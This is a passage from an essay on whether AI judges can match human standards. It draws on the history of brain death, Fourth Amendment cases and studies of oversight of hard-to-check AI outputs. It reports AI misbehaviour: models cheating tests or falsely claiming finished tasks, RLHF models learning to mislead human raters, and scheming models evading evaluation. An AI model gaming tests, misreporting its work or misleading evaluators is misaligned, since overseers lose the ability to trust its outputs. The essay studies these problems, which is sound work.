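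With most gaps, a system in doubt could ask its designer. Carlsmith gives three reasons why this may not work for manipulation. The situation may be too complicated for a person to understand, or there may be no time to ask. The most interesting reason is that explaining the situation to people also influences them, and the system may be able to tell that their answer will depend on how it presents the question.

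In 1971, Lichtenstein and Slovic showed that people's preference between two simple bets could depend on whether they were asked to choose one or to name a price for each. Both questions were honest, but neither was neutral. An AI judge that asked a company's staff whether their chatbot's sales technique was manipulative would also have to choose how to ask. If the staff had no settled standard, that choice could decide their answer, and the judge could then report that the company agreed with it.

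## How shared standards fared when new technology arrived

People had to extend shared standards to unforeseen cases long before AI, and whether they still agreed is evidence about premise 3. New machines have repeatedly presented doctors and judges with situations that nobody had in mind when the standards formed. Sometimes they kept agreeing, but sometimes people who had agreed for generations found that they no longer did, as with the definition of death.

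### When heart, lungs and brain failed together

For most of history, when a person's heart, breathing, or brain failed, the other two failed within minutes. *Defining Death Anew* (Clinton, 2025) explains that the brain dies without the blood that the heart and lungs supply, and the heart and lungs stop without stimulation from the brain.

Three doctors of that time might have defined death differently, one as the end of heartbeat and breathing, another as the end of all brain function, and the third as the permanent loss of consciousness. They would have signed almost the same death certificates, so an audit of their verdicts would have found no problem.

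American courts treated the definition of death as settled. In *Smith v. Smith* (1958), a car crash had killed a man at the scene and left his wife in a coma until she died 17 days later. A petitioner offered to prove by "modern medical science" that both had died in the crash, since neither ever regained consciousness. The Supreme Court of Arkansas refused to hear the evidence. It held that someone who is unconscious but breathing is not dead, and that this needed no proof.

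By then, mechanical ventilators were making it possible to keep air moving through the lungs of a patient whose brain had stopped working, so that the heart went on beating. The three doctors would now have disagreed:

| Patient | Heartbeat and breathing | All brain function | Consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart has stopped for good, no machines | Dead | Dead | Dead |
| No brain function, heart beating on a ventilator | Alive | Dead | Dead |
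| Permanently unconscious, breathing unaided | Alive | Alive | Dead |

### Deciding who is dead

In *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968), a Harvard Medical School committee led by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher proposed criteria for pronouncing a patient dead. The patient had to be completely unresponsive, make no movements, make no effort to breathe during three minutes off the respirator, and have no reflexes. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity would help confirm the diagnosis. Doctors also had to rule out extreme cold and sedative drugs as causes, and repeat the tests at least 24 hours later.

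The committee gave two reasons for a new definition. Patients in this state were a great burden on their families, on hospitals and on people waiting for beds, and obsolete criteria could cause controversy over organs for transplantation. Neither reason is a discovery about what death is. Closer to one is the committee's observation that a stopped heart had been an accurate enough criterion only because the brain then died within minutes. On that reading, doctors had always cared about the brain and used the heart to check on it. But the committee also advised doctors to declare the patient dead before turning off the respirator, explaining that otherwise they would be turning it off on someone who was still alive under the law at the time.

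Harvard Medical School's committee wrongly expected that no legislation would be needed, since courts left the criteria for death to doctors. In May 1968, surgeons in Virginia had removed the heart of Bruce Tucker, who had a severe brain injury, without his family's consent, and the family sued for wrongful death. The surgeons won in 1972 on the ground that Tucker was already dead when they operated. Kansas had passed a statute recognising brain death in 1970, and other states followed with differently worded laws. By 1980, as Clinton recounts, lawyers worried that patients in the same condition could be legally dead in one state and alive in another.

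The Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model statute that American law commissioners published in 1980, was meant to end inconsistent verdicts about whether a person was dead. Under the act, a person is dead after the irreversible loss either of circulation and breathing or of "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". A presidential commission defended the act in a report the next year. Some philosophers wanted to count the permanent loss of consciousness as death, while some opponents of brain death wanted doctors to wait until the brain had been physically destroyed. The commission took a position between them and deliberately avoided saying what death fundamentally is, because an answer would have reduced support for the act. This approach worked very well for getting uniform verdicts, and most states adopted the text.

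The standard still contained an ambiguity that its drafters had not noticed. Bernat (2023), in *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act*, points out that "irreversible" could mean that nobody *can* restart the circulation or that nobody *will*. Alexander Capron, who directed the commission's staff, told him that they had missed the distinction when they wrote the report. It now matters because some surgical teams use pumps to restore circulation in the bodies of organ donors whom doctors have declared dead after their hearts stopped. Capron later said that they had meant "permanent", the weaker sense. That may be true, but it is hard to know which sense they meant when they had not yet noticed that there were two.

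### Agreement without a shared reason

The statute left the standard for death unstated, and interviews published in 1989 suggest that doctors and nurses didn't share one either. Stuart Youngner and colleagues interviewed 195 physicians and nurses who were likely to be involved in obtaining organs for transplant. They asked about the legal and medical criteria for death and about the ideas behind the interviewees' own judgements. Only 35% correctly identified the criteria, 58% didn't apply any coherent concept of death consistently, and 19% had a concept under which permanently vegetative patients would also be dead. The 35% figure could reflect only ignorance of the law. The 58% figure is more relevant to premise 3, because people who apply no consistent concept have no settled standard for an evaluator to match.

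For *A survey of American neurologists about brain death*, Joffe, Anton and colleagues (2012) mailed a questionnaire to 500 neurologists and analysed the 192 usable replies. Only 3% were uncomfortable diagnosing death by brain criteria. But when they chose from a list of acceptable reasons why brain death is death, 27% picked the official one, that the brain no longer integrates the functions of the body. Almost half picked a reason to do with consciousness, personhood or the soul. When asked to explain it in their own words, half gave no concept. And 54% said that brain death and cardiac death are not the same state, although American law treats either as sufficient for death.

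About 60% of the neurologists didn't take part, and those with firm views may have been more likely to reply, but that would not easily explain the pattern. Doctors agreed about the patient on the ventilator, but many did so for reasons that would lead them to disagree about the patients in the bottom row of the table, whom a consciousness standard counts as dead but no society treats as dead. The verdicts of 1950 had agreed because different standards happened to give the same answer, and to a fair extent this was also true of the new verdicts.

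The same thing has happened between countries. To diagnose brain death, British doctors test for the loss of brainstem function, while American law requires the loss of all brain function. Bernat reports that the two criteria nevertheless lead to nearly identical verdicts. They differ for the rare patient whose brainstem is destroyed while the rest of the brain survives.

The standard also no longer matches the tests that doctors use to apply it. Up to half of the patients who meet the American Academy of Neurology's criteria still release a hormone under the brain's control. Under the plain wording of the act, these patients have not lost all brain functions, but the academy considers the remaining function inconsequential. The Uniform Law Commission, which produced the act, set out to revise it. More than 100 outside observers took part, and the commission paused the work indefinitely in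 autumn 2023.

The neurologist Ariane Lewis, in Scientific American's *The Legal Definition of Death Needs to Be Clearer*, wants the law to match current tests. Peter Langrock, a lawyer on the commission, argues in OPB's *Debate simmers over when doctors should declare brain death* (2024) that the act works and that revising it would only make state laws diverge. A survey described by NYU Langone found support for revising the act, but deep division between medical organisations and patient groups over how to revise it. The leaders of the drafting effort, Thumma, Weeks and Farahany (2024), say in *By Statute or by Common Law?* that changing an existing law faces different hurdles from writing the first one.

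New Jersey makes an exception for patients whose religious beliefs reject brain death, and continues treatment until the heart stops. In December 2013, doctors in California declared a girl named Jahi McMath dead. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where she stayed on a ventilator until 2018. For more than four years she was legally dead in one state and alive in the other, and no further medical fact about her would have resolved the disagreement.

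### Thermal imagers and phone records

Judges share more than doctors do, since they work from the same constitutional text and published precedents. The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and well into the twentieth century courts decided what counted as a search largely by asking whether officers had trespassed. This worked while officers had to enter a building to learn what was happening inside. Electronic listening devices made entry less necessary, and since *Katz v. United States* (1967) the usual test has been whether someone had an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

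In 1992, a federal agent in Oregon and a man working with him pointed a thermal imager at Danny Kyllo's house from a car across the street. Part of the building was unusually hot, which suggested lamps for growing marijuana. The two men had learned something about the inside of the house without touching it. An appeals court first ruled against the government, then withdrew its opinion and ruled for the government after the judges on the panel changed.

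The U.S. Supreme Court split five to four in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) over whether police had conducted a search by aiming a thermal imager at a house. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that police conduct a search when they use technology to learn anything about a home's interior that they could otherwise have learned only by entering, at least if the technology is not in general public use. He wanted to preserve the degree of privacy that people had when the Fourth Amendment was adopted. Justice John Paul Stevens replied for the dissenters that the imager had only measured heat on the outside of the walls, and that a neighbour might notice the same heat from snow melting on the roof.

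The justices' usual alliances didn't predict this split. The Los Angeles Times (2001) noted that Scalia and Clarence Thomas, both conservatives, joined three justices whom they frequently opposed. The liberal Stevens wrote for himself and three more conservative colleagues. Scalia based his reasoning on the home and the founding era. The three liberals in his majority signed the opinion without writing separately, so we don't know whether they would have reasoned the same way on their own.

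In a later case, *United States v. Jones* (2012), all nine justices agreed that police had conducted a search when they attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and followed it for four weeks, but they gave different reasons in their written opinions. Five relied on the physical contact with the car. The other four relied on the length of the tracking, which they thought violated reasonable expectations of privacy. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the four that, before computers, the greatest protections of privacy had been practical. Police rarely followed anyone for a month because it took too many officers.

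Phone records made it possible to track people without touching anything they owned. Police investigating a series of robberies obtained 127 days of location records for Timothy Carpenter's phone from his phone carriers. Older precedents let police collect information that people had given to a business, such as the numbers they dialled. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), Chief Justice John Roberts and the four liberal justices held that collecting the location records was a search, because people don't really choose to give phone companies a record of their movements. Each of the four dissenters wrote an opinion. Several stressed that the records belonged to the companies, but one, Neil Gorsuch, thought Carpenter might have had a good claim of his own to the records if his lawyers had argued it properly.

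Four justices sat in both *Kyllo* and *Carpenter*. Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Stephen Breyer voted for the defendant each time, and Anthony Kennedy voted for the government. Clarence Thomas voted for the defendant in *Kyllo* and the government in *Carpenter*, but he may have applied the same standard in both. Someone who thinks the Fourth Amendment protects a person's own house and papers can consistently object to the thermal imager and accept the use of the phone records. The justices' reasons in *Jones* did not consistently match their votes in *Carpenter*. Samuel Alito, who had written about the practical protections of privacy, dissented in *Carpenter*, while two justices who had relied on physical contact were in the majority.

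*Carpenter* covered days or months of location records and left open whether a few hours of them were also protected. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) identifies this as the central issue in *Chatrie v. United States*, where police had tried to find a bank robber using location data from phones near the scene. On 29 June 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the Court extended protection to these shorter records, even for users who had opted into Google's location history. The vote was six to three, with Alito again dissenting.

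### The disputes that never happened

These examples are a biased sample. People remember the definition of death because it caused trouble, and they read about *Kyllo* because it was a close case. The legal scholars George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that parties tend to settle when they can predict the result, so a disproportionate share of the cases that go to trial are close. The Supreme Court hears only about one in a hundred of the cases brought to it, and it favours questions on which lower courts have disagreed.

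The bias could be large. Suppose new technology raises 1,000 legal questions, of which 980 are easy and 20 are hard. If all the hard ones reach a court and 1% of the easy ones do, the law reports will contain 20 hard cases and about 10 easy ones. A reader would conclude that shared standards fail two-thirds of the time, when they failed 2% of the time.

Thumma and colleagues put brain death at less than 0.5% of American deaths and about 2% of those in hospitals. A doctor who judged death by heartbeat and one who judged it by brain function would therefore still agree on more than 99.5% of deaths today, so the arrival of the ventilator hardly changed their agreement rate.

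People have extended many standards to new technology with little dispute. The law of murder is older than the car, but no serious lawyer argued that it didn't cover a driver who deliberately ran someone over. Since the 1950s, surgeons have stopped patients' hearts and lungs for hours while a machine circulates their blood. These patients are dead by a crude test of heartbeat and breathing, but nobody seems to have seriously proposed declaring them dead. In *Riley v. California* (2014), all nine justices agreed that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested, though they may search that person's pockets without one.

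In the heart surgery, the old signs of death conflicted. The heart was still, but the brain was intact and the patient would probably wake up. Everything that people cared about for its own sake favoured "alive". In *Riley*, similarly, the old reasons for searching pockets had been to find weapons and stop suspects destroying evidence. The information on a phone can't injure an officer, and police can stop a suspect deleting it by taking the phone away. Searching a phone also reveals far more than searching a wallet. Both differences counted against the search, so nobody had to weigh its justification against its intrusiveness.

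A simple model captures the difference. Suppose that judges approve a case when

$$w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 > 0$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ measure how far two considerations favour approval, with negative values counting against it, and the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ are positive. If the two considerations always point the same way, all such judges give the same verdicts whatever their weights. Now take a case with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$. A judge with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 gets 0.4 and approves, while one with the weights reversed gets −0.4 and rejects. No number of earlier cases could have revealed this difference.

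Real standards aren't sums, but the model separates two possible failures. The judges may have had different weights all along, in which case premise 2 was false and the new machine revealed the difference. Or they may never have had any weights, because they had never needed to choose, in which case premise 3 was false. Thomas seems to be an example of the first, and the 58% of Youngner's interviewees who applied no consistent concept seem closer to the second. An evaluator trained on every death certificate signed before 1950 would have matched the doctors almost perfectly and still returned some verdict on the first patient on a ventilator.

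### Technology and moral concepts

Tsjalling Swierstra, a philosopher of technology who studies how inventions change morality ("technomoral change"), compares moral norms to routines that people follow without noticing them until something interrupts them. This would explain why nobody had worked out in advance which sign of death mattered most. A standard example in this field is the contraceptive pill, which separated sex from the risk of pregnancy and so forced people to ask which of the two their sexual norms had been about.

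Robert Baker, a historian of medical ethics, uses the ventilator and organ transplantation as an example of what he calls moral disruption, in which an innovation undermines established norms without clearly leading to new ones. Philip Nickel analyses this as moral uncertainty. In his account, people disagree and may also stop knowing what they owe one another. The doctors in Virginia didn't know whether they were operating on a donor or killing a patient until a court decided the question four years later.

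Jeroen Hopster and his colleagues distinguish cases in which people have no concept for a new thing from cases in which two existing concepts both seem to fit. Both "alive" and "dead" seem to fit the patient on the ventilator, who is warm but beyond recovery. Knowing the old concepts better doesn't help much in such cases, because the concepts themselves conflict.

In both histories, agreement failed where a machine separated features that had always occurred together. People restored it by decision, through a committee, legislatures and a majority of nine votes. Where nobody had the power to decide, as with the revision of the death act, the disagreement continued. The new standards were not necessarily arbitrary. Bernat defends brain death as the biological death of the organism as a whole, and if he is right, the Harvard committee adopted a correct standard partly for practical reasons.

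The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel expects more such separations. He argues that human moral systems developed around human beings and could break down if very different minds appeared. He imagines a creature that can split into a million individuals and later merge back into one. If each individual gets a vote, the creature can split the day before an election, outvote everyone else and merge afterwards. We have never had to specify whether votes belong to bodies, to streams of experience or to lasting persons, because every voter so far has been one of each.

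The imaginary company could face a small version of this. Its staff have always thought that every complaint deserves a proper answer, but until now each complaint took a customer some time and was annoying to write. A customer's AI agent can send 10,000 polite and slightly different complaints about one bill. Nobody can tell from the 300 verdicts on billing answers whether the staff valued answering every complaint or every person who complained.

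## When outputs exceed what either party can judge

The stronger chatbot's tax advice raises a different problem from the 10,000 complaints. Tax law usually determines which advice is correct, so premise 3 holds. But premise 4 fails if the evaluator can't apply the law to the new answers.

### Hard to produce, hard to check

Some outputs that nobody at the company could produce are still easy to judge. Most people need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051, but they can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 works. Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, recommends judging AI systems by results wherever possible. For example, one can time a program to check whether a model has made it faster. The staff could judge some of the chatbot's software repairs this way without understanding them.

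A test result is evidence only about the cases the test covers. In one of Huyen's examples, a function that finds the largest number dividing two others should return 5 for 15 and 20. A function that returns 5 for every pair would also pass that test. Programmers therefore write many tests, but a fix can still fail on a case that none of them includes.

For other outputs, checking can take as much skill as producing. Huyen notes that most people can tell when a first grader's math answer is wrong, but few can do the same for PhD-level math. Anyone can reject a gibberish summary of a book, but they may have to read the book to judge a fluent one. A long proof, such as the one OpenAI claimed in September 2026 for the Navier–Stokes equations, is hard to check unless a computer can verify each step. A flaw in a contract amendment may go unnoticed until the parties have a dispute.

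Only the outputs that are hard to check are superhuman in the sense that matters for delegation, however difficult the others were to produce.

### Agreement without accuracy

Suppose the stronger chatbot writes 1,000 tax answers, and 300 of them have flaws that neither the staff nor the AI judge can see. If both approve every answer, they agree 100% of the time, but each is right only 70% of the time. Kappa is undefined here because two judges who always approve would also agree 100% of the time by chance, so the formula divides zero by zero.

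Agreement might fall at first as the answers got harder, which would give the company a warning, but it might not keep falling. The table assumes that staff and judge approve all 700 sound answers and that each independently notices a certain share of the 300 flawed ones.

| Share of flaws that each notices | Agreement rate | Kappa | Accuracy of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 100% |
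| 80% | 90.4% | 0.74 | 94% |
| 50% | 85% | 0.41 | 85% |
| 20% | 90.4% | 0.15 | 76% |
| 0% | 100% | undefined | 70% |

As the two parties notice fewer flaws, their agreement falls until each notices half of them, then rises again. Agreement is 90.4% whether each party notices four flaws in five or one in five. Kappa differs between these two cases, but only because the table assumes that the parties notice flaws independently. If both notice the same 60 blatant flaws and miss the same 240 subtle ones, agreement is 100% and kappa is 1, but accuracy is only 76%.

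This second pair share a blind spot. An evaluator can easily acquire the designer's blind spots by learning from the designer's verdicts. If the staff never notice when an answer ignores a filing deadline, a judge trained to match them learns to approve such answers. On the company's dashboard, a judge that caught all 300 hidden flaws would show only 70% agreement with the staff, and the company might well replace it with one that agreed with them on every answer.

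### Tasks that people supervise badly

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes in detail where such blind spots are likely. It examines a plan to have AI agents do more and more of the research on making later AI systems safe. The paper calls a task *crisp* if it has clear criteria for success that experts reliably agree on, as with proving a theorem. A task is *fuzzy* if its criteria are unclear and reasonable experts may disagree. Many fuzzy tasks cause no trouble. For example, people can recognise a bus in a photo without being able to define one exactly. Bowkis and colleagues worry about *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, where the criteria are unclear and human judgement is also systematically flawed.

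A judgement can be flawed only if the question has a right answer. In their main example, developers would estimate the probability that a new model is *scheming*, or covertly pursuing an aim of its own, before they release it. The model either is or isn't scheming, even if nobody can find out directly, so this example is a problem for premise 4. Other fuzzy tasks may have no right answer, and those would be a problem for premise 3.

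Human research also contains errors that reviewers miss, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why AI research would be worse. Developers train AI systems on human approval, which removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves those they don't. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would make, and reviewers may not think to look for them. For instance, an agent testing whether another model was scheming might name the file "scheming_test", which would reveal the test to that model. Agents can also write so much that reviewers have to hurry, and some of the agents' arguments may depend on concepts that people can't follow.

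The remaining reason is that AI systems with the same weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose ten papers conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be one in ten billion. But if all ten depend on a single assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, the chance is at least 5%. A reviewer who checks every paper carefully and finds no fault could still be far too confident that the model is safe.

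Training on approval is the more important of these reasons. A reviewer is most useful when her blind spots differ from the author's, so a person might quite easily see a mistake that no person would make. But once training has removed the unfamiliar mistakes that people notice, the ones that remain are hard for people to see. An AI reviewer, by contrast, may well share the author's blind spots.

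Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument rather than an experiment, and the evidence they cite from current models is only partly relevant. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible task in 29% of samples. Researchers could count these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible, and Bowkis and colleagues concede that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily.

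### Higher approval, same accuracy

To measure a blind spot, experimenters need questions whose answers they know but their participants can't easily work out. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) report an early experiment of this kind in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on scores that imitate people's ratings.

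The researchers trained small models on two tasks, answering questions about long passages and writing programs. People then judged whether outputs from before and after training were correct, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for an answer and ten for a program, and earned more for correct verdicts. The researchers checked the verdicts on answers against right answers that a group with no time limit had already established, and the verdicts on programs against a large set of tests that the judges didn't see.

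After training, the share of outputs that people approved rose by 6 to 9 percentage points for answers and 14 points for programs, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone, yet people also approved more of the wrong outputs on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. The share approved rose from 30% to 48% for wrong programs. For wrong answers, it rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another.

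The programming task is especially relevant to premise 1. The researchers had noticed that people usually test a program on a few simple cases, so they trained the model on a score that gave a program full marks if it passed the two simplest tests. This crude evaluator's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts. That was almost as high as the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63), and higher than the correlation between people's verdicts and actual correctness (0.49). The evaluator agreed with people partly because it missed the same errors they did.

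The models in this experiment are now very old and were small even for their time, and people with more time would have caught more mistakes. But the result doesn't depend on a few careless judges. On the programming task, 90% of the judges made more errors after the model was trained, even though they spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests of their own. When the researchers trained models on actual correctness instead, the models improved and their wrong outputs misled people far less often, so the problem came from what the original score didn't measure.

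### When checking increases confidence

People might do better if they had more time and could look things up. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated how likely each of two possible answers was to be correct. They then saw an answer from GPT-4, a 2023 model that was right on 75% of the questions, and a warning that the model was usually but not always correct. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave their final estimates.

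After their research, participants chose the right answer about 74% of the time, which made them no more accurate than the model they were checking. Half of them had received a list of questions from the model to guide their research, but they did no better than the rest. When the model was wrong, people's confidence in its answer rose after they saw it and rose again after they did their research. It rose less than when the model was right, so the research had some value. But many participants reasoned that if they had found nothing against the answer, it was probably correct. One wrote that no information "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

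Failing to find a mistake is good evidence that an answer is right if the person searching could expect to find one. A tax lawyer who finds nothing wrong after an hour's search therefore has some reason to trust the answer. A layperson who doesn't know which rule to look up would probably find nothing either way, so their failure to find a mistake is weak evidence. If staff at the imaginary company researched the chatbot's tax advice and took finding no mistake as a sign that it was right, they would agree with an approving judge more often, including on the answers that were wrong.

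Recchia and colleagues also found a problem with some earlier, more encouraging evidence. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reexamined the transcripts and found that, on the questions of factual knowledge, people did best when they hadn't talked to the model at all, and longer conversations went with more mistakes. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, however. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the others.

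Such a strategy can look like good oversight. Say that a person knows 40% of the answers and would have to guess between two options on the rest, for a score of 70%. A model is right 75% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. By answering what they know and copying the model otherwise, the person scores

$$0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.75 = 85\%$$

which beats both. But on the questions they couldn't answer, they have caught none of the model's mistakes. If all the questions are beyond them, they score 75%, exactly like the model, and agree with it every time.

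The participants weren't experts, and the help they received was simple. Recchia and colleagues say we can learn little from their result about better forms of oversight. Specialists in each subject had checked the answers, so the questions were well within some people's competence. Still, the conditions resemble those at the company, whose staff have a search engine, 20 minutes and a judge that is usually right.

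### Experts and unfamiliar ideas

Experts have a similar problem with ideas at the edge of their own field, where nobody knows the answer yet. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016), 142 researchers at an American medical school scored 150 proposals for research on hormone-related diseases. Each researcher scored 15 proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them, which gave 2,130 scores. A librarian labelled every proposal with standard medical keywords, and Boudreau's team measured a proposal's novelty by the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature.

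The most novel proposals got lower scores than otherwise similar ones. A little novelty raised a proposal's score, and the drop came mainly from the most novel fifth. Boudreau and colleagues estimate that going from the least to the most novel proposal lowered the score by more than two and a half points, after adjusting for things like the topic and the author's publications. But without these adjustments, the difference was only a quarter of a point, which could easily be chance.

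Reviewers scored the novel proposals lower on average. They disagreed a good deal about all kinds of proposals, but no more about the novel ones, so someone who looked only at the level of agreement would have had no sign that these proposals were different. If novelty merely made proposals harder to judge, one would expect some reviewers to overrate the novel ones and others to underrate them, which would have spread out the scores. Boudreau and colleagues think reviewers misunderstood ideas from outside the established way of thinking. But Boudreau and colleagues couldn't observe how good the proposals really were, and they don't rule out that very novel research is worse on average.

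AI judges may not correct this. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI-written paper reviews focus too much on technical validity and give novelty less weight than expert reviews do.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, tested how good research ideas were by having experts carry them out. In an earlier study, experts had scored ideas for research on language models without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them, and the AI system's ideas scored higher. The researchers then randomly assigned 43 of the ideas to 43 other experts, who each spent about 100 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. A panel of 58 reviewers scored the results, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

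| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

After the experiments, the AI ideas lost their lead on every measure. The human ideas' small lead could be chance, since there were only 43 projects, but the AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores, and that difference is too large to be chance. Scores before and after the experiments were only weakly correlated, so the experts' initial scores were a poor guide to which ideas would do well.

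The researchers, quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), explain that reviewers often speculate when they see only an idea but can go by the results when they see a finished project. That makes sense for effectiveness but less for novelty, because an experiment can't change whether somebody had the idea before. Perhaps reviewers recognised old ideas more easily once they saw the details, or disappointing results lowered their opinion of everything else.

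Selection may be another reason the AI ideas fell further. According to the summary in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, the AI system generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic and ranked them in a tournament. Best-of-n selection on that scale favours ideas that look good to the ranker. If the same features raised both the ranker's and the experts' ratings, the winners would also have looked better to the experts than they were. The human authors hadn't chosen from thousands of ideas, so theirs had less room to fall.

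### Missing competence or a missing standard

Experts who disagree about an unfamiliar output may lack the competence to judge it or a common standard for judging it. An agreement rate doesn't distinguish between these causes, as a 2026 study illustrates.

In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches for research ideas that fit together but that no existing group of researchers is likely to propose. A second AI system turned ideas from this and other methods into research reports, and GPT-5.5 judged which report in a pair was better. To check its judgments, the researchers asked 50 people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise to compare one pair each, with five people for each of ten pairs. GPT-5.5 agreed with 68% of the 50 verdicts, while two experts who saw the same pair agreed with each other 58% of the time. In eight of the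 ten pairs, GPT-5.5 chose the report that most of the experts preferred.

Artiles and colleagues conclude that the judge follows expert consensus more closely than a typical expert does, and they use it for 224 further comparisons. But 50 verdicts are very few, and they acknowledge that their human study is small. The margin of error on the 68% figure runs from 54% to 80%. Experts tossing coins would still have reached at least 58% agreement about 9% of the time.

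Even if the figures are exactly right, two quite different stories fit them. Suppose that one report in each pair really is better and that each expert recognises it with probability 0.7. Two experts then agree

$$0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$$

of the time. A perfect judge, which always picked the better report, would agree with an individual expert 70% of the time and with the majority of five experts on about 84% of pairs. These figures are very close to the ones in the study.

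Now suppose instead that neither report is better, but one is on a more fashionable topic, which leads each expert to prefer it with probability 0.7. A judge that always picked the fashionable topic would produce the same three figures. So we can't tell from these figures whether a judge is always right about reports that experts find hard to assess or just picks the more fashionable topic when neither report is better.

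One could test which explanation is true by giving the experts what they may lack, such as more time, better data or the result of an experiment. They should work separately, because people who discuss a case may converge for social reasons. If their verdicts then agree, they had a standard but couldn't apply it. If they know all the relevant facts and still disagree, they probably use different standards or have none. The dispute over whether Jahi McMath was dead was of this second kind. In contrast, the experiments that Si and colleagues commissioned greatly changed what reviewers thought of the AI ideas.

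Knowing more about a subject may not make reviewers agree more. Boudreau and colleagues measured how close each proposal was to its reviewer's own field. Reviewers from nearby fields were harsher by about a point, presumably because they could see more of the problems, but their scores were as widely spread as those of reviewers from distant fields. This is evidence against lack of competence as the main source of the disagreement, though even the closest specialists may be unable to predict which new research will work.

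The reviewers in that case quite plausibly lacked a shared standard. The school asked them to score a proposal's impact on "disease care, patients, or research" and didn't tell them how to weigh one against another. Two reviewers might expect the same results from a project and still score it differently, because one cares more about patients next year and the other about what scientists will learn. It would help to ask reviewers in advance which results would change their minds. If both would withdraw their support after a failed trial, they share at least that part of a standard.

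Most of these tests need either an outcome or somebody more competent than the people who disagree, and both are harder to find for stranger ideas. Artiles and colleagues tried to use later publications as a check. They trained a version of their system only on papers from before 2025 and had it pick 10,000 combinations of concepts out of 1.1 million. When the system looked only for concepts that fit together, its picks included 762 of the 2,424 combinations that appeared in papers from 2025, about 36 times as many as expected by chance. As the researchers gave more weight to unfamiliarity, the number fell to 453, then 31, then zero. They suggest that the least familiar ideas need more years to appear. Until then, there are no papers to compare them with, and even publication wouldn't show that an idea is good.

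### Move 37

Experts can nonetheless learn to judge outputs that were once beyond them, as they did with a famous move in the board game go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals hardly ever played at that stage. Commentators found the move very strange, and one said he had thought it was a mistake. According to DeepMind, AlphaGo had estimated the chance that a human would play it at about one in 10,000.

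AlphaGo won the game and the match, four games to one. Professionals came to regard move 37 as brilliant and began to try similar moves.

An evaluator trained to agree with professionals as of early 2016 would have marked the move down. It would have agreed with them very closely, and shared their mistake. Everyone already accepted that a good move is one that helps to win, and that the rules determine who has won. The professionals could not see that this move met that standard, and the result of the game gave them a reason to look again.

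Winning a game is weak evidence that any one move in it was good, since a player can make a mistake and still win. As Huyen says of chess, it's easier to evaluate the outcome of a game than the strength of one move. The case for move 37 became convincing because AlphaGo and its successors kept winning, and because players could study the position and see what the stone did later in the game. Two games later, in the fourth game, Lee played a surprising move, and AlphaGo lost after answering with several moves that the commentators correctly thought were bad. Someone who had learned from move 37 to trust the program's strange moves would have been wrong about these.

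A game of Go provides an outside check within hours, at almost no cost, and players can repeat it as often as they like. Checking the research ideas took about 100 hours of expert work each. The company may not learn that a piece of tax advice was wrong until the authorities audit a customer three years later, and by then its judge may have approved the same advice thousands of times. Bowkis and colleagues think that science has usually recovered from errors of judgement by correcting them repeatedly in this way, but they fear that this won't work for the safety of very advanced AI. If developers wrongly conclude that such a system is safe, they may discover the mistake only after releasing it.

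## Mathematics and software in 2026

Mathematicians have an outside check that is nearly as quick as finishing a game of go. They can write a proof in *Lean*, a programming language with a small program, the *kernel*, that rejects any step that doesn't follow logically. In 2026, AI systems began to produce proofs that hardly anyone could read, along with Lean versions that a computer could check. Programmers had long relied on automatic tests in a similar way, and stronger models exposed faults in those too.

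### A proof that compiled

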